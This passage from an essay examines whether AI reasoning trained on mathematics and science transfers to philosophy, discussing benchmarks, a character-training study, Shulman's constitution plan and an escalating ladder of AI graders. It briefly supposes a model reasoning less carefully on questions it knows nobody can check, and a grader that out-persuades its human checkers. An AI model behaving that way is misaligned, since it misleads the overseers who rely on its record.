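Ratings, rubrics and debates all depend on somebody who can judge philosophy. Developers could avoid this dependence if enough training on mathematics, science and forecasting also made a model good at philosophy.

### Skill that nobody selected for

The main evidence that general reasoning ability can transfer to philosophy comes from humans. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and Bentham's Bulldog points out that solving Newcomb's problem didn't help with either. But evolution did produce a general ability to reason, which people later applied to philosophy, with some success in his view. For example, he thinks it plausible that philosophers now know logical positivism is false, though serious philosophers once believed it. Logical positivism was roughly the doctrine that a statement is meaningless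 unless experience or logic could verify it. If a process that didn't select for philosophical ability produced humans with some philosophical knowledge, developers who deliberately train for it should be able to do better.

One objection is that people may know only the philosophical truths that depend on human attitudes. If moral facts are facts about what people would value under ideal conditions, it isn't surprising that people have some insight into them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human attitudes don't determine whether God exists or which theory of time is true, and that people seem to know things about these subjects too. If moral facts do depend on human attitudes, an AI system should be able to discover them more easily, because it could study people.

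He also considers whether a system that can't feel pain could understand why pain is bad. He says that models trained on human writing already agree that pointless agony is bad, and that if moral insight requires consciousness, people should create conscious AI systems to do the reflecting.

How far the argument from evolution goes depends on how much philosophical knowledge people have. Refuting logical positivism was an achievement, but it ruled out one theory without establishing another. Someone who thinks most philosophical knowledge consists of such refutations should expect a general reasoner to be good at refuting theories and perhaps no better than people at finding true ones.

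In 2006, the philosopher Sharon Street drew a much less hopeful conclusion from a similar premise. She argued that evolution shaped people's moral judgments because some judgments helped them reproduce. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, it would be a remarkable coincidence if those judgments matched them. Bentham's Bulldog's argument works only if general reasoning can correct bad starting points, and Street's argument is a reason to doubt that it can, at least in ethics.

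A model trained only on mathematics and code would have no obvious reason to acquire moral intuitions. Real models get them from human writing, so imitation would partly explain any success they have in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He is unsure whether general superintelligence would bring exceptional philosophical ability.

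### Whether philosophy is one more science

Transfer is more likely if philosophy uses the same abilities as science. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural science. In his view, it makes progress through the small contributions of thousands of researchers, and differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. Theoretical physics might be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. If so, a system that excels at theoretical physics would already have many of the abilities that philosophy requires.

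Wei Dai thinks philosophy is exceptional because people have no good explicit account of how to do it. For science they have at least an idealized one, called Solomonoff induction. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express and gives a hypothesis whose program is *n* bits long a starting weight of

$$2^{-n}$$

It then adjusts the weights as observations come in. No computer could carry this out in full, but it describes what ideal learning from data might look like, and nobody has a similar description for philosophy. Wei Dai is therefore suspicious of the idea that the same training methods would happen to work equally well for both.

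Even if Williamson is right, developers still have a problem, because similar subjects can provide very different feedback. An AI system that concluded that 2 + 2 = 5 would soon fail at some task, but one that wrongly concluded that only average well-being matters, and not the total, could still design bridges and predict elections well. Its abilities might transfer from science to philosophy, but philosophy wouldn't provide the corrections that kept them accurate in science.

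### Ability and inclination

Carlsmith lists abilities that philosophy shares with other subjects, including rigour in logic and mathematics, careful analysis in law, calibration in forecasting and sensitivity to language in literature. He suggests training models in these too. He thinks much of philosophy is plausibly just clear reasoning and habits that have worked where answers can be checked, such as preferring simple theories.

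This is a good reason to expect AI systems to develop, by default, the capability for philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, though they may develop it late. Carlsmith notes that people will want help with alignment from systems that aren't yet superintelligent, and that giving those systems the capability early might require special data and effort. His main worry is still whether they would be disposed to use it.

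Training in one subject can change a model's philosophical inclinations in another. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, researchers wrote descriptions of an agent that is cautious with its resources and trained four open models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to behave as if they were always given such a description. The training used 960 open-ended decisions about topics such as personal finance and charitable giving. The researchers then gave the models problems like Newcomb's.

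All four models now agreed somewhat less often with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news and so favours taking only box 2. Three of them agreed more often with causal decision theory, which favours taking both boxes. Average scores on a general knowledge test stayed within 1.5 percentage points of their starting values.

The researchers think the shift toward two-boxing suits a cautious agent. If an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what thousands of copies will choose, one risky bet looks like thousands of separate bets whose wins and losses would mostly even out, so it has less reason to avoid the risk. They may be right, but the changes were small, and the training was about caution, not which boxes to take. A developer training a model to be a careful financial adviser could make it slightly more likely to two-box without noticing.

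### What extended reasoning adds

Since late 2024, developers have used verifiable rewards, mainly in mathematics and programming, to train models to reason at length before answering. If that skill transferred easily, it should also help models judge philosophical critiques. In their 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, with only one model in each pair using this extended reasoning. The table shows the ranking error used earlier for six of the pairs. Lower is better, and random ratings score 0.173.

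| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.139 | 0.138 |

Across all ten pairs, extended reasoning reduced the error in six, increased it in three and made no difference in one. The average improvement was about 0.001, and each figure had a margin of error of around 0.02. Cooper and colleagues believe longer reasoning can help with this task, but their best guess is that developers train it mainly on mathematics and coding, and that this training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. In the same tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model without extended reasoning, had an error of 0.103. OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length,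 had an error of 0.122, though the margins of error overlap.

The later test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found a larger benefit from reasoning, which cut Claude Opus 4.8's error by 23%, from 0.0651 to 0.0501, but Qwen's by only 8%. This may suggest that by 2026 the best models had learned to apply their reasoning to philosophy.

However, the two tests compared different things. In 2025, the models without extended reasoning still wrote an analysis before giving their ratings, as Claude Opus 4 did when it misjudged the critique about Aunt Dahlia, so the test measured what extended reasoning added to ordinary written reasoning. The 2026 test compared written reasoning with almost none. The figure for Opus 4.8 without reasoning is also approximate, because the experimenters had to turn off its extended reasoning and average eight quick ratings. To find out whether transfer had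 improved, somebody would have to repeat the 2025 comparison with Opus 4.8.

### Decision theory with an answer key

Some questions about Newcomb's problem have checkable answers. DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) contains 407 of them, all multiple-choice, along with 130 questions about a model's attitudes that have no agreed answers. Caspar Oesterheld wrote the great majority of the questions, and Emery Cooper independently checked the answers. Random guessing gets 40% of the 407 right, according to Epoch AI.

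*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of both attitude and capability questions. One attitude question is whether an agent should cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. One capability question is whether Alice, who is about to face a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should buy a sleep mask and wear it.

Suppose Alice would take both boxes if she saw the million, but only box 2 if she couldn't see inside. A reliable predictor would leave box 2 empty if Alice could see inside and fill it if she wore a mask, so the mask would be well worth buying. One-boxers and two-boxers can agree about this and still disagree about what Alice ought to do with ordinary boxes.

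Cooper and colleagues report that by August 2026, Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly. So the best models can reason very well about predictors and copies. But a model could answer all 407 questions correctly and still take either side on Newcomb's problem, as professional decision theorists do.

### Why the index is rising

DTBench makes up a fifth of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, on which 0 is random guessing. ACCoRD, the test of logical coherence, makes up another fifth, and LMCA, the test of judging critiques, makes up the remaining three-fifths. Since a perfect judge would score only about 85 on LMCA, Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is

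$$0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91$$

On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. The scores don't cover newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, has since reported their releases.

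This rise could have happened because reasoning skills transferred from mathematics and code, because better training text and more computing power improved models generally, or because developers trained their models on philosophical arguments and ratings of them. Scores on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but they would rise in all three cases, so they can't show which explanation is right.

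Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash did best among their companies' models on many other benchmarks, but not on this index. So general ability probably isn't the whole explanation, although small differences between models from the same company could be due to chance.

Small amounts of targeted data could also have a large effect. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, 262 rated critiques were enough to halve Qwen's ranking error, and the paper concludes that models have considerable conceptual ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out. A company that hired a few philosophers for a month could therefore considerably raise its score on the largest part of the index. The benchmark team developed the index in collaboration with Anthropic, whose model ranked first. This isn't evidence that Anthropic trained on such data, but outsiders know too little about how companies train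 their models to rule it out for any of them.

A developer could test for transfer from checkable subjects by making three copies of one model. It would train the first copy further on mathematics and code, train the second on rated arguments, and leave the third unchanged. If the first copy improved on new critiques as much as the second did, that would be strong evidence of transfer.

Transfer had not brought models up to the level of human experts by early 2026. Cooper and colleagues cite a report from that period in which METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that AI agents were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to check, but had significantly worse judgment than human experts.

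### Choosing a reasoner by its record

Developers could also use checkable questions to decide which kind of reasoner to trust. Bentham's Bulldog credits this four-step plan to the researcher Carl Shulman and calls it arguably the most promising.

1. Write several "epistemic constitutions", or sets of rules for reasoning. They might differ in how much they trust intuitions, whether they prefer intuitions about particular cases or about general principles, and how they balance a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data.
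2. Train a superintelligent system to follow each constitution.
3. Test the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
4. Put the philosophical questions to the systems that did best, and trust their answers.

This plan offers a reason, independent of any philosophical school, to prefer one method over others. But it assumes that the rules that work best on checkable questions also work best on uncheckable ones. The following example uses three systems with invented scores.

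| Rules | Correct scientific forecasts | May a surgeon secretly kill one patient to save five? |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefer simple theories and ignore moral intuitions | 90% | Yes |
| Strongly prefer simple theories but count moral intuitions as evidence | 90% | No |
| Weakly prefer simple theories and count moral intuitions as evidence | 80% | No |

The forecasts eliminate the third system but leave the other two tied. The weight a system gives to moral intuitions determines its answer about the surgeon but doesn't affect any scientific forecast, so more forecasts wouldn't break the tie.

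Other rules affect both kinds of question but might need to be applied differently to each. Physicists have learned to distrust some very strong intuitions, such as the intuition that all observers must agree on whether two distant events happen at the same time. A system that distrusted all intuitions might do well in physics, but it would also discount the judgment that torturing someone for fun is wrong.

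A preference for simpler theories raises the same difficulty. Under Solomonoff's weights, a moral theory that takes 20 more bits to state than utilitarianism starts out about a million times less probable. If each independent moral judgment is 1.2 times as likely under the longer theory, it would take about 76 judgments to make up for the extra length, or about 38 if each extra bit counted half as much. Forecasting could show which penalty works best for theories about the physical world. But if morality grew out of many different human needs and habits, we have little reason to expect the true account of it to be as simple as those theories.

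Bentham's Bulldog accepts that philosophy may require different rules or the right starting intuitions. But he argues that training a superintelligence might also produce generally accurate intuitions, because many human errors come from biases that AI systems need not share. For example, people tend to care too little about the difference between a thousand deaths and a million because they can't picture either. His argument is plausible for errors about large numbers, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the common horror at the surgeon is a bias or an insight.

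The assumption is partly testable. A developer could choose the best constitution using only mathematics and physics, then see whether it also did best in economics and history. If different constitutions did best in different checkable subjects, it would be rash to trust the chosen one in ethics. The developer could also use questions that people once considered philosophical. For example, it could train a system only on texts from before 1800 and ask whether living things need a special vital force, a question that biologists have since answered. But the old questions that scientists have answered are probably the ones most like science.

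A system may also recognize which questions people can check. Its record on those shows what it can do, but it might still reason less carefully, or by different rules, on the rest. Carlsmith's distinction between capability and disposition therefore applies to this plan too.

### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a plan he calls the escalating ladder. Philosophers design tests, grade models on how well they reason, and use the grades to train models that are somewhat better than most philosophers. Those models grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. At each step, the grader has to recognize philosophy that is better than what it could produce itself. He thinks people can do this, and that it would be a bit surprising if the ability abruptly disappeared at some higher level.

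In some subjects, recognizing good work is much easier than producing it. Anyone can check a completed sudoku. But in chess, confirming that a move is the best one can be as hard as finding it, because both require considering every reply. A beginner can tell that a grandmaster is good because the grandmaster wins, but philosophy has no equivalent of winning. An argument is good only if every later objection to it fails or can be answered. Readers who now recognize Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* as excellent can draw on some forty years of other people's objections, while a grader in a training run might have a minute to judge an argument.

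Developers could at least check whether a model uses a concept the same way when it grades as when it writes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) proposes measuring how often it does. For example, a developer might ask a model to write an argument that assumes its own conclusion, then ask a separate copy whether the argument does so. If the two copies often disagreed, the model would be a poor candidate for the next generation of graders. Even if they agreed, both could be using the concept wrongly.

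Small grading errors can add up over the generations. Suppose that each grader's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with those of the grader before it, and that its errors are independent of all earlier errors. After *n* links, the correlation with the philosophers' own scores is

$$\rho_n = 0.9^n$$

The last column of the table shows how often the final grader would put two arguments in the same order as the philosophers if scores are normally distributed. The 0.9 is an invented figure.

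| Links | Correlation with the philosophers | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 61% |

Guessing would get half of the pairs right, so after ten generations little of the philosophers' judgment is left, even though each grader agreed closely with the one before it.

Agreement with the philosophers falls faster if the graders' errors aren't independent. Suppose each grader scores elaborate arguments a little higher than the last one did. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and when every change is in the same direction, the angles add up. A correlation of 0.9 at each link corresponds to about 26 degrees, so four links make about 103 degrees, whose cosine is −0.23. The fourth grader would then tend to give higher scores to the arguments that the philosophers thought worse. This is the worst case, but reinforcement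 learning tends to push models further toward the grader's existing biases.

But the graders are supposed to become better than the philosophers. A fifth-generation grader that had discovered important new arguments would also disagree with them, so a correlation of 0.59 could be a sign of either progress or decay. The philosophers could read the grader's reasons where they disagree with it and see whether they are convinced. By then, though, the grader might be better at convincing people than the philosophers are at spotting its mistakes.

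Philosophers could also regrade a sample of arguments in each generation and correct the grader. This would stop the errors from multiplying, but only for arguments that philosophers can still judge. Even the first generation of graders needs such corrections. In the Counterexample Game, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted almost twice as many counterexamples as the human raters did.

### When models agree

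Bentham's Bulldog suggests building several ladders with different models and trusting them where they converge. He would also count similar answers from very different approaches, such as his ladder and Shulman's plan, as evidence. But the models learn from much of the same human writing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they reached their answers independently.

Suppose five models all say that people should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In this invented example, each would be right 70% of the time if it worked independently. Their agreement would then multiply the odds in favour of two-boxing by

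$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^5 \approx 69$$

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all five simply repeat a view they picked up from the same texts, and that this view is also right 70% of the time. Their agreement then multiplies the odds by only

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.7^5}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.3^5} \approx 2.9$$

A single model's answer would multiply the odds by 2.3, so the other four add very little. Fifty models in complete agreement would also multiply the odds by 2.3, because fifty independent models would almost never all agree, and their agreement would be nearly conclusive evidence that they had copied.

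Models can also agree for reasons other than shared writing. The experiment with cautious agents suggests that training a model's character can change its views on decision theory. If every company trained its assistants to be prudent, their models might all move slightly towards two-boxing, and someone comparing them could mistake this agreement for evidence that two-boxing is correct. Some agreement is also due to chance. Two models that answered at random would agree on about 34% of the decision-theory questions used in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*.

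Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement. If two models give incompatible answers to a question that has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the models had started with different views, or if they agreed on something that few people believe. A developer could train one model mainly on analytic philosophy and another mainly on classical Indian philosophy, then look for conclusions that both reached but that are rare in both sets of texts. The models couldn't easily have copied such a conclusion, but they might still have derived it from moral intuitions that evolution gave to people in both traditions, and Street would ask why anyone should trust those intuitions.
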